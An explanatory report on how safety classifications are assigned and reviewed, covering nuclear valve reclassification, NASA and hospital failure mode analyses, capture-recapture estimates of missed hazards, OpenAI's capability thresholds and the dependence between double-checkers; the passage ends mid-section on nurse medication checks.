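# Independent and cross-functional review of safety classification decisions

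## What is a safety classification, and what does changing it alter?

A safety classification is the category that engineers or regulators give to a system, a component, a failure or, more recently, an AI model, according to the harm that could result from failure or misuse. The category determines which requirements apply: how strictly the item must be designed, how often it must be tested, what paperwork its spare parts need, and who outside the project can review it. High-hazard industries classify their equipment because operators could not give every bolt the attention that a reactor's emergency cooling pumps receive. A reclassification is a move to a higher or lower category, and it can change how a plant treats a component even when the component itself stays the same.

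US nuclear plants normally have to measure leakage through valves on narrow pipes (one inch across or less) that run through the wall of a reactor's containment, the sealed structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. This measurement is called a Type C test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a voluntary rule, lets plants reclassify their equipment by how much each item matters to risk. If such a valve is reclassified as having low safety significance, the plant no longer has to do the Type C test. The valve must still close in an accident, and the plant must still inspect and test it well enough to have "reasonable confidence" that it will. The plant must also still do the Type A test, which measures leakage from the containment as a whole.

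According to the Commission, leakage typically has to reach about 100 times the permitted rate before it raises risk significantly, because the accidents that dominate the risk are those in which the containment breaks or the release bypasses it. A 1994 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body, had found that extending the interval between Type C tests from 2 years to 10 raised the baseline risk by less than 0.1 percent at one type of plant. The Commission was going further, to no Type C tests of these valves for the rest of a plant's life. It justified this by pointing to pessimistic assumptions in the study, such as counting a pipe as leaking when only one of its two valves leaked. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody had measured the effect of stopping the tests entirely. The argument also depends on the valve being able to close fully, which the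 leak test was never designed to check.

The valve loses other requirements besides the leak test. Under the current text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, equipment of this class is also exempt from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on quality assurance, qualifying electrical equipment against accident conditions, event reporting and most maintenance monitoring. The supplier no longer has a legal duty to report defects, and the Commission decided not to require plants to tell suppliers about this change. A downgrade therefore reduces the information the regulator receives about the item's performance, although the plant must still collect its own inspection data and act on them.

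### What goes into a class

Before anyone can classify a component, someone has to work out how it could fail. A failure mode is one specific way in which a component or step can fail, and the valve has several: it may fail to close, fail to open, close when nobody wants it to, or close and leak. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing such modes one by one and rating the effect of each. The steps in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission*, written after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, are these:

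1. Identify the functional components of each system.
2. List the ways in which each component could fail.
3. Trace what each failure would do to the system, and find its worst effect on the vehicle, the crew and the mission.
4. Assign the class that matches that worst effect.

Serious items then went on the critical items list, NASA's list of Shuttle components whose failure could cause the loss of the crew, the vehicle or the mission. If a listed item did not meet the programme's redundancy requirements, engineers had to improve its design or apply for a waiver, using test data, inspection data and failure history to justify keeping the item.

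The class depends on the listed failure modes, so a mode missing from the list cannot raise it. The analysis also treats a component's failure modes separately. For the valve, the regulator dropped the test for leaking but kept the requirement to check for failure to close. In its guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks plants to consider a component's active functions (moving, switching), its passive function of holding pressure and its importance in any risk model that covers it. Different portions of one item may be in different classes.

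Only some safety classifications take account of probability. NASA's was based only on the worst effect a failure could have. A committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, objected that items in the top classes differed substantially in how likely they were to fail, and asked NASA to rank them by probability. Aviation regulators classify a failure by its effect, then use the class to set how rare the failure must be. Nuclear plants that adopt the 2004 rule use probabilities in the classification itself. These come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core.

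Basing a safety class on the probability of failure is circular, because the class affects how strictly a part is maintained, which can change that probability. The yearly risk from a pipe rupture is *f* × *C*, where *f* is how often the pipe ruptures and *C* is the chance that a rupture leads to core damage. Suppose *f* is one in 10,000 a year and *C* is one in 1,000, so the pipe contributes one in ten million a year and is given a low class. The plant may now inspect and repair it less strictly. If *f* then rises tenfold, so does the risk, and the number that justified the low class no longer holds. For pipes and other pressure-holding parts, US plants have used methods that set the probability of failure to 1 and consider only the consequence, which laxer repair does not change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025) explains the reasoning.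 However, these methods rate some parts higher than their real risk would justify.

### Four scales

The scales below come from very different fields. The newest is from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which sorts its models by capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of creating a qualitatively new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

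| Scale | Classes, mildest first | What decides the class | What the strictest class brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, Space Shuttle | 3, 2R, 2, 1R, 1 | Worst effect of a failure: loss of mission (2), loss of life or vehicle (1). R marks items whose backups must all fail first | A design that meets the redundancy requirements, or a waiver |
| Aviation failure conditions | Minor, major, hazardous, catastrophic | Effect on the aircraft, the crew and the people aboard | No single failure may cause the condition, and its probability must be extremely low |
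| US nuclear plants, traditional scale | Non-safety-related, safety-related | Whether the plant needs the item to withstand a fixed set of accidents | Quality assurance, qualification, prescribed tests, reporting |
| OpenAI | Below High, High, Critical | What the model could help someone do, or do by itself | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

For large airliners, US and European regulators set a rough maximum probability per flight hour for each class of failure condition: one in 100,000 for major, one in ten million for hazardous and one in a billion for catastrophic. The class also determines how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and verify the software involved.

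The traditional nuclear scale has only two classes. The 2004 rule divides each of them by whether the item's function is significant for safety, which makes four. The small valve is in the class for safety-related equipment of low safety significance.

OpenAI's scale differs in kind from the others because a model can reach Critical by being very good at its job, for instance at finding security flaws, whereas a Shuttle seal or a reactor valve does harm by failing. A list of failure modes would not capture that, so the evidence has to come from tests of what the model can do. The thresholds may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

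### Upgrades, downgrades and changes that nobody makes

An upgrade moves an item into a stricter class. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models at High for cybersecurity, and first announced that it could not rule out Critical for its model Astra. After more tests, it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. Nuclear plants can also upgrade equipment when they find through the risk model that a pump or power supply classed as non-safety-related on the old scale matters a good deal in a severe accident.

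A downgrade moves an item the other way, as with the valve. Both moves leave a record, and somebody has to justify them.

A missed reclassification leaves no record. Suppose engineers give a valve a low class because a second valve backs it up, and years later a modification removes the second valve. The first valve's class is now too low, though nobody has made a decision about it. To guard against this, the Code of Federal Regulations requires plants that use the 2004 rule to review changes to the plant, and update the classes where appropriate, at least once every two refuelling outages. The National Research Council committee had asked NASA to link engineering changes to the failure analysis, and NASA answered that it would assess each change request for its effect on Criticality 1 or 2 hardware. As worded, that check starts from items already in the serious classes, so it might well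 miss a change that turns a Criticality 3 item into a critical one.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A safety class that is too low removes protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 2004 that lighter treatment might raise failure rates, and it required plants to show with reasonable confidence that any resulting increase in risk would be small. When its staff later reviewed one proposed set of criteria, they were concerned that some areas would rate low even though flooding analyses put the chance of core damage, once a flood had occurred, above one in 1,000. Plants could then repair parts in those areas with "lower-quality materials with unknown failure probabilities".

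Classifying an item too high wastes money and attention. The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, won approval in 1997 to apply lighter quality assurance to items of low significance, but it saved less than it had hoped because replacement parts still had to meet separate requirements for earthquakes, accident conditions and pressure equipment. Most estimates of the amounts involved come from interested parties. Mirion (2025), a supplier of radiation-monitoring equipment, hosts slides with utilities' own figures for what they save by buying reclassified items without the nuclear paperwork: $150,000 for each containment spray pump motor at Xcel Energy and $900,000 for each control-room chiller at the Tennessee Valley Authority. These are selected successes, and the slides include no outside audit. For AI, part of the waste is computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring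 at about 20 percent, which would be a lot for a model that did not need it.

The loss of attention is harder to measure in money. In trials, one early method for classifying pipes and similar parts rated almost all the equipment as highly significant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nobody loses protection that way, but when nearly everything is in the top class, the classification doesn't help an inspector decide where to look first.

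The consequences of the two errors also appear at different times. An operator that classifies equipment too high pays extra every year and can see the amount in its invoices. One that classifies it too low may save money for decades before an accident in which the equipment is needed. Someone responsible for a budget will therefore always want to correct the first error, but someone has to be assigned to look for the second.

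### Who reviews the decision, and with what power

Organisations try to catch both errors by having more people examine the decision, in two ways that are easy to confuse. A cross-functional review uses reviewers from several disciplines, such as design, operations, maintenance and safety analysis, who may all belong to the project. An independent review uses reviewers who did not do the work and do not answer to those who did. A review can be cross-functional without being independent, or independent without being cross-functional, as the proposal to downgrade the small valve can illustrate.

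| | Reviewers answer to the managers who want the downgrade | Reviewers do not |
|---|---|---|
| **One discipline** | A second risk analyst in the same department rechecks the calculation | A risk analyst at the regulator rechecks the calculation |
| **Several disciplines** | The plant's operators, designers and risk analysts agree on the class in a meeting | A regulator's team of operations, design and risk specialists examines the class |

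Cross-functional membership and independence guard against different failures. A maintenance engineer may know that this make of valve sticks, which a risk analyst could not learn just by being independent. The same engineer may keep quiet if the plant manager has already promised the savings. US nuclear rules require the panel that assigns the classes to have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains this requirement does not restrict whom the members answer to. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional team of the company's own safety leaders.

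A reviewer can be independent in several ways. Personal independence means only that the reviewer is not the author. Managerial independence means that the reviewer reports to a different boss, though both bosses may report to the same person. Financial independence means that neither the reviewer's pay nor their future work depends on the answer, and organisational independence means that the reviewer works for a separate body. A reviewer can have one kind without another. After the Challenger accident, NASA had outside contractors check the prime contractors' failure analyses. Rockwell checked Martin Marietta's work on the external tank, and Martin Marietta checked the work of Rockwell's Rocketdyne division on the main engines. The two firms were separate organisations, but both earned money from the Shuttle, and each was checking the company that checked its own work.

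Reviewers differ in what they can do about a bad decision. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. A signatory shares responsibility for the decision, but refusing to sign may only delay it if the manager can find another signatory. A reviewer with the power to block must consent before the change can go ahead. The Safety Advisory Group is an adviser under the OpenAI framework. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, from research to internal use to release. This makes the review compulsory but doesn't settle who can refuse to let the model advance.

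A plant may not use the 2004 rule until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved the plant's classification method through a licence amendment. The plant's panel then assigns the classes one system at a time, without asking the Commission for permission again.

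## What failures do multidisciplinary teams leave out?

The people who list the failure modes used to assign a safety class may leave some out. Much of the evidence on these omissions comes from hospitals, which adopted FMEA from the aerospace and car industries and can compare its results with their own incident reports.

### Two teams and one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, built on a 2009 exercise in which they recruited two multidisciplinary groups from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Working in parallel and following the same method, each group carried out an FMEA of prescribing, giving and monitoring vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics whose levels staff have to check by blood test. Both groups described the process as five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each group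 listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The groups also scored the failures very differently, so they would have spent money and effort on different things.

The researchers reported a 17 percent overlap by dividing the 17 shared failures by the 100 entries on the two lists. But each shared failure appears on both lists, so the groups found 83 distinct failures (50 + 50 − 17), and the overlap is 17 of 83, or about 20 percent. Each group found about a third (17 of 50) of the failures the other found.

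### Estimating what neither team found

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how many failures are on neither. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and count the tags. If a third of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this capture-recapture method to lists of hazards. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries on the two lists and *m* in common, the estimated total is

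*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

For the two hospital groups this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. The groups found 83 between them, which leaves about 64 that neither group listed.

The formula is right only if each group is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other group found it. In practice, some failures are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody. Suppose the process has 300 possible failures. Forty are obvious, and each group has a 60 percent chance of listing any one of them. The other 260 are obscure, and the chance is 10 percent. On average, each group would list 24 obvious failures and 26 obscure ones, 50 in all, and the two lists would share 17 (14.4 obvious and 2.6 obscure). These counts match the hospital groups' results, but the formula would give 147 failures, less than half of the 300.

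Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and a failure that no group would think of does not affect the overlap. Groups short of time may be especially prone to shared blind spots. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups of radiotherapy staff mainly listed common failures from routine practice, which the organisers attributed to limited discussion time.

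Differences in wording have the opposite effect. One group may write "wrong dose" where another writes "dose not adjusted for kidney function", and somebody has to decide whether these are the same failure. If ten more pairs on the hospital lists were really the same, the groups would share 27 failures, the estimated total would fall to about 93, and only about 20 would be missing from both lists. Matching is hard to do consistently. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two researchers independently decided which risks on two lists matched. Their first judgements agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), and a category for partial matches had to be added. The figure of 64 is therefore very uncertain in both directions.

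### Omitted doses and other things that do not happen

Shebl and colleagues then compared the two groups' lists with reports about the two drugs in the trust's incident database from between January 2006 and January 2009. They kept 22 of the 52 reports after excluding those about, for example, children and patients on dialysis. Thirteen of the 22 incidents were of types that the groups had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route and seven were omitted doses.

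The groups understood the process but left out the possibility that someone might not carry out a step. Their maps contained the same main steps as a flowchart by a researcher who had spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards.

The sample is small and may not be typical. The researchers invited 70 people to join the groups and only 14 took part, so a fuller team might have thought of omitted doses. When they sent the finished analysis to the other 56, three replied, all of them senior doctors. One pointed out that the groups had missed failures in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age. The incident database is also a poor measure of what goes wrong, since staff report only a fraction of it. In one comparison the researchers cite, reporting systems detected about 6 percent of the harmful events found by a review of patient records. Omitted doses may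 also be overrepresented in the reports, because they can leave a gap in the patient's chart and so may be easier to notice than miscalculated ones.

But a later study of a different treatment found a similar pattern. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre with two years of incident reports. The FMEA team had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers. Of 38 incidents, 13 matched none of the team's failure modes. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff should have taken but didn't. The other two were a technical fault and a failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed.

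Gilmore and Rowbottom noted that the team had mostly discussed wrong actions and had said less about missing or late ones. They suspected the scoring system. An FMEA team has to score every failure for severity, and a delay or a poor explanation often has no measurable physical effect, so it may not seem worth listing. The process map may also contribute, since it shows what people do at each step and a team can easily ask only how they might do it badly.

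The proportions of missed incidents are fairly close, at 41 percent in the antibiotic study and 34 percent in the lung study. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite another radiotherapy analysis that missed 13 of 33 incidents, or 39 percent, and *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites one that missed 42 percent. Some of this agreement may be chance, because the result depends on how broadly a team words its entries. The lung team had a single entry for a planner producing a plan that the machine could not deliver, which covers many different mistakes. A team that listed those mistakes separately could have left some out and so missed a larger share of incidents.

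### Failures outside the diagram

Teams can also miss failures because of the material they receive at the start. Potts and colleagues studied a north London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five analysed the service on the same day. One spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours on the structured what-if technique, a form of brainstorming with prompts. Both worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

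The FMEA group identified 72 risks and the what-if group 61, and each group found fewer than half of the other's risks. Counting partial matches as halves, the researchers estimated that the service had about 190 risks in all, which would leave about 80 on neither list.

Earlier investigations of incidents at this service and observation of its staff had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both groups largely missed it. The shared diagram covered only what the service itself controlled, so it left out patients' transfers between organisations. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" it because it did not fit the procedure, and it never reached the final results. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. The capture-recapture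 estimate cannot account for such omissions, because both groups made them.

Hazard reviews of process plants have a comparable gap. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a multidisciplinary team works through a plant's engineering drawings. At each point, the leader combines a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with what should happen there to give a deviation such as "no flow", and the team looks for its causes and consequences. The guide words are supposed to make the search complete, but Rushton, Gowers and colleagues warned in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a team may still fail to recognise a cause even when it considers the right deviation. HAZOP also gives the team several chances to spot the same hazard from different points on the drawing, but the repetition is tedious and people may stop offering ideas.

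Some of the ten offshore operators in their survey studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately, while others included them in the study of normal operation. The researchers considered the combined approach deficient in some cases, because these periods are often more dangerous than normal operation. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, regards inadequate study of these periods as the main reason HAZOP teams miss accident scenarios. It says it found this gap in over 80 percent of the thousands of studies it has audited. The consultancy sells services in this field, so its figure needs some caution, but its diagnosis is consistent with the survey.

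### How complete are industrial analyses?

Caseley and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to compare two industrial teams. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each had to identify the hazards under the same safety standard. Their analysts had similar experience and spent 344 and 350 hours on three related tasks. One safety auditor compared the two hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first auditor's results, compared them at the end.

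Excluding some optional features that the Ministry later dropped, the two contractors' lists had 45 and 33 entries at the halfway point, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Each contractor still missed some apparently simple things. For example, one left out inadequate ventilation and the other left out excessive vibration.

| Comparison | Entries on each list | In common | Estimated total | Share of total found by each team | Found by neither |
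|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues | 50 and 50 | 17 | 147 | 34% and 34% | 64 |
| Warfarin clinics, Potts and colleagues | 72 and 61 | About 23 | 190 | 38% and 32% | About 80 |
| Defence equipment, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 68 | 67% and 49% | About 12 |
| Defence equipment, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 47 | 85% and 87% | About 1 |

The defence teams appear to have missed far less than the hospital teams, as we would expect of professional analysts with hundreds of hours compared with staff who were new to the method and had an afternoon. But the two groups were also counting different things. A hazard such as "high noise level" is much broader than a failure at one step of a process, so there are fewer hazards to find and two teams are more likely to agree on them. Both contractors used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects, and the estimate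 would not include a hazard absent from everyone's checklist. Different auditors did the matching at the two points, which could account for some of the improvement.

Comparing an analysis with accidents is a better test. Caseley and colleagues summarise experiments by Suokas on HAZOP. Of the hazards that the experiments identified and that HAZOP is designed to look for, it found 89 percent. It found 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. The second figure is lower, as one would expect, because accidents can involve hazards that the method doesn't cover. It suggests that industrial teams miss many hazards, though somewhat fewer than the hospital teams did.

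The consultants Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, studied two processes that each ran at several sites and compared the HAZOPs from each site. A hazard was as likely to be recognised by one site alone as by all of them. Supposedly identical plants differ in small ways, and some of those differences may be real differences in hazard, but an operator who had only one site's analysis could not know what the other sites had found.

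The choice of method also has some effect. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a test in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used three methods to derive safety requirements for software. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, was the least effective, and FMEA came second. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) was the most effective but took longer. Its users examine the commands that control a system and ask, among other things, what happens if a command is not given. The hospital teams seem not to have asked that question. However, students working on software differ greatly from a hospital team or a plant's safety panel, and the experimenters wanted to repeat the test with professionals.

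### What an omission does to the class

Where a component's class is set by the worst failure effect on its list, as on NASA's Shuttle scale, omitting a failure can make the class less severe than it should be, but never more severe. Suppose a team lists three failure modes for a pump and rates them 2, 3 and 3, where 4 is the worst. The pump's class is the maximum, 3. A missing fourth mode rated 4 would have raised the class to 4, while one rated 3 or lower would have left it at 3.

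The same holds for a risk estimate that adds up the contributions of separate accidents, since including a missing accident could only raise the total or leave it unchanged. It doesn't hold for relative rankings, because leaving out one accident gives the others a larger share of the total, which may make the equipment involved in them look more important than it is.

Unlike omissions, errors in rating can make a result too high or too low. The antibiotic groups tended to rate severity high. Staff who reported the incidents described them all as causing no harm or minor harm, while the groups gave most of the corresponding failures between 5 and 7 out of 10. These high ratings might compensate for some omissions, but Shebl and colleagues were comparing what had happened on particular occasions with what might happen, and a class based on the worst effect has to reflect what might happen.

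Omissions make the class too low only when the team misses every failure mode that has the highest rating. Suppose a team has a 40 percent chance of missing any given failure mode, roughly the proportion of incidents that the hospital teams missed, and its misses are independent. The chance that the class is too low is then 40 percent if one mode has the highest rating, 16 percent if two do, and about 6 percent if three do. An item that can cause a disaster in only one way is therefore the most exposed to this error.

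This calculation assumes that teams miss severe failures as often as mild ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the lung study, the incidents the team had not foreseen were low in severity, so adding them to the list would not have changed its highest rating.

The main European evidence is a benchmark exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001, reported in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. To identify hazards, some worked down from a major release to its causes, others worked up from the failures of individual devices, and others used checklists of possible releases. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important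 hazardous events.

This agreement is reassuring, but an ammonia plant has a limited number of large tanks and pipes, and any competent analyst will consider what happens if one bursts. The teams had also seen the same documents, made one joint visit and shared the answers to their questions. They agreed much less on how likely the events were. For a rupture or disconnection while a truck was unloading, the estimates ranged from about 1.5 in ten million a year to nearly 4 in a thousand, a factor of about 25,000. The teams also defined "catastrophic" differently, so two of them could find the same event and put it in different classes.

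The warfarin study gives the opposite result. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 hazards that it thought needed further analysis. The other group fully identified none of them, partly covered five and missed seven, including writing down the wrong dose. Potts and colleagues gave that group only a third as much time, which probably explains some of the gap. Teams probably find the worst failures more reliably when these are large, physical and well known to the industry than when a small slip in paperwork can have serious consequences.

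Listing a severe failure does not guarantee that anyone acts on it, either. Many hospitals rank failures by multiplying scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. The lung team gave treating the wrong patient the maximum severity of 10 but scored it 2 on each of the other scales, for a product of 40. That put it 31st out of 36, whereas a rule based on the worst effect alone would have put it at the top. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4, and Shebl and colleagues considered multiplying them mathematically invalid.

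### Does a mix of disciplines help?

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of team composition, although guidance on these methods almost always asks for a multidisciplinary team. Both antibiotic groups were multidisciplinary. Potts and colleagues gave each of their groups three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, so that any difference between the groups would not come from the mix of disciplines. Shebl and colleagues concluded that a team must be multidisciplinary to identify as many failures as possible, but they had no single-discipline team for comparison.

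These studies show that a mix of disciplines is not enough to make a list of risks complete or repeatable. Two groups with the same five roles, working in the same service on the same day, identified mostly different risks, although they used different methods.

The lung study indirectly indicates how much a mixed team may add. One physicist drafted a list of 34 failure modes from old risk assessments and his own knowledge of the process. He sent it to the rest of the team, and they removed two and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from one member of a seven-person team drawn from three professions. The others might have added more if they had started without a list, since a long list from a colleague can look complete. They had much more effect on the scores. Before the meeting, the members' ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34 failures,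 and they settled these differences by discussion. The disagreement may have been more between individuals than between professions, though.

Shebl, Franklin and colleagues (2012), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, interviewed 21 people who had used the method and led medicines teams in British hospitals. Most were positive about the structure and the multidisciplinary team, though some also doubted that the results were valid. These opinions don't show whether a mixed group finds more failures. Experience is not a reliable substitute for a mix of disciplines either. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

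To settle the question, researchers would have to give a fair number of equal-sized teams, some from one discipline and some mixed, the same process to analyse, the same method and the same amount of time. They would then need to check the teams' lists of failures against later incidents. Two teams are too few, because any difference between them could be due to the particular people on each team.

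### Finding what the team missed

Incident reports are the most direct way to find failures that a team has left out. After reading its own centre's reports, the lung team added four failure modes, including required scans not taken and delays in planning. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, permanently connected an incident reporting system to an FMEA database. They tested whether the reports could validate an earlier analysis and supply real error rates. The connection also addresses the tendency of a one-off analysis to go out of date as staff, equipment and guidelines change.

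Incident reports can only add failures that have already happened, but rare failures often decide a safety class. Rushton and colleagues pointed out that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation is not enough evidence that a plant's protective systems are adequate, because the tolerable rate of failure is so low. A new design has no incidents of its own, so its developers can at best use those from similar systems.

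Direct observation can help find failures that a process map leaves out. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review of surgical care, found five studies that combined a modified FMEA with observation. The failures they identified included poor handovers, understaffing and hierarchical barriers between staff. But the observer has to be looking for failures. In the antibiotic study, the two weeks on the wards were used to check the groups' process maps, which were correct, and the missing doses were found only through the incident database.

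Gilmore and Rowbottom also proposed a simple change to the meeting. Once the team has agreed on the process map, it should ask what ensures that each step takes place, which would naturally lead it to discuss omissions and delays. They did not test the idea, but it is aimed at the gap that both hospital studies found.

Adding a second team, as NASA also did for the Shuttle after Challenger, is the remedy with the clearest numbers. The second antibiotic group raised the number of known failures from 50 to 83, or from 34 to 56 percent of the estimated total. On the same assumptions, a third group would raise it to about 71 percent, and each further group would add less. These percentages are too high if the groups tend to miss the same failures, so a second team is more useful when it uses a different method and different documents and has not seen the first team's list. In the defence project,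 the Ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed, which was possible only because the Ministry had paid for two lists.

The difficulty is that these analyses take a lot of staff time. The lung analysis took about 30 hours, and another radiotherapy team needed 258 hours for a much more detailed one. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 processes for analysis and completed eight. For seven of the others, participants could not find time for even one team meeting.

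## Does an independent signature mean an independent check?

Having a second team repeat the analysis from scratch is expensive, so in most organisations one person or team does the analysis and somebody else reads and signs it. The second signature helps only if the reviewer notices errors that the analyst missed. Suppose each of them misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer misses everything the analyst missed, one error in ten still gets through, and the second signature makes people more confident in the analysis without catching any more errors.

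### How much a second check adds

Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have had formulas for the cases in between for more than forty years. The formulas come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980, final version 1983). Its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. In the table, *N* is the share of errors the second checker would miss when working alone. The table gives the share the second checker misses among errors the first has already missed, with a worked example for two checkers who each miss 10 percent alone.

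| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | With *N* = 0.1 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five THERP equations are versions of one formula. If *a* is the degree of dependence, the second checker's miss rate after a first miss is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*, where *a* is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent at the five levels. Under this formula, the second checker repeats the first one's miss in a fraction *a* of cases and checks independently in the rest, with a miss rate of *N*.

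Dependence therefore raises the joint miss rate proportionally more for careful checkers than for careless ones. Two people who each miss 1 percent of errors would together miss 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. With low dependence they miss about 6 in 10,000, because the second checker, however careful, misses at least 5 percent of what the first one missed. For the less careful pair in the table, low dependence raises the joint miss rate by less than half.

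The five values of *a* are largely a matter of judgement. According to Yang and Park, the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data were available, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. The formulas are useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second check shrinks, but a figure such as 0.023 is not a measurement of any real pair of reviewers.

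Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from experiments. They used records of students raising reactor power from 2 to 50 percent on a simplified nuclear plant simulator, and counted how often two steps of the procedure both went wrong. For their eight example pairs of steps, their estimates of *a* were between 20 and 100 percent, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate depends on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the examples don't include any pairs with no sign of dependence. Yang and Park also took the basic error rate, 0.001, from another method. And the same student carried out both steps, which is likely to produce more dependence than a check by someone else.

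### Where the dependence comes from

Users of the handbook choose a level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. When two people review a safety class, the most direct link between them is that the second sees the first one's answer. A reviewer who opens a file already marked "low significance" may check whether the reasoning is coherent instead of working out what the class should be.

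Shared material and training have a similar effect. Two reviewers with the same diagram will both miss what it leaves out, as the two warfarin groups did. Sharing a manager can make both reviewers reluctant to report the same problem, a concern that also applies to the Boeing engineers who checked their own company's work on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Reviewers may also rely on each other, with the first assuming that a later check will catch any mistake and the second assuming that a competent colleague has already done the hard part.

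Older models rate dependence by what two actions have in common. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model in 2021, based on how the first failure changes the circumstances in which the next person acts. This seems closer to what happens in a review. When an analyst overlooks a hazard, the next reader receives a document that looks complete, and so has less reason to look for the hazard than if there were no document.

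Yang and Park also compared features of the paired steps. Dependence was about 40 percentage points higher when the two steps were the same type of task, and 26 points higher when the operator performed them in the same area of the display. But dependence was also 28 points higher when the two steps needed different kinds of thinking. The researchers suggest that a diagnosis followed by an action may really be one continuous task. These results are preliminary, and the six features tested explain little more than a third of the variation. They fit the idea that a reviewer who repeats the author's task with the author's materials adds less than one who approaches the question differently.

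### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals offer the best field evidence, because many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find the errors.

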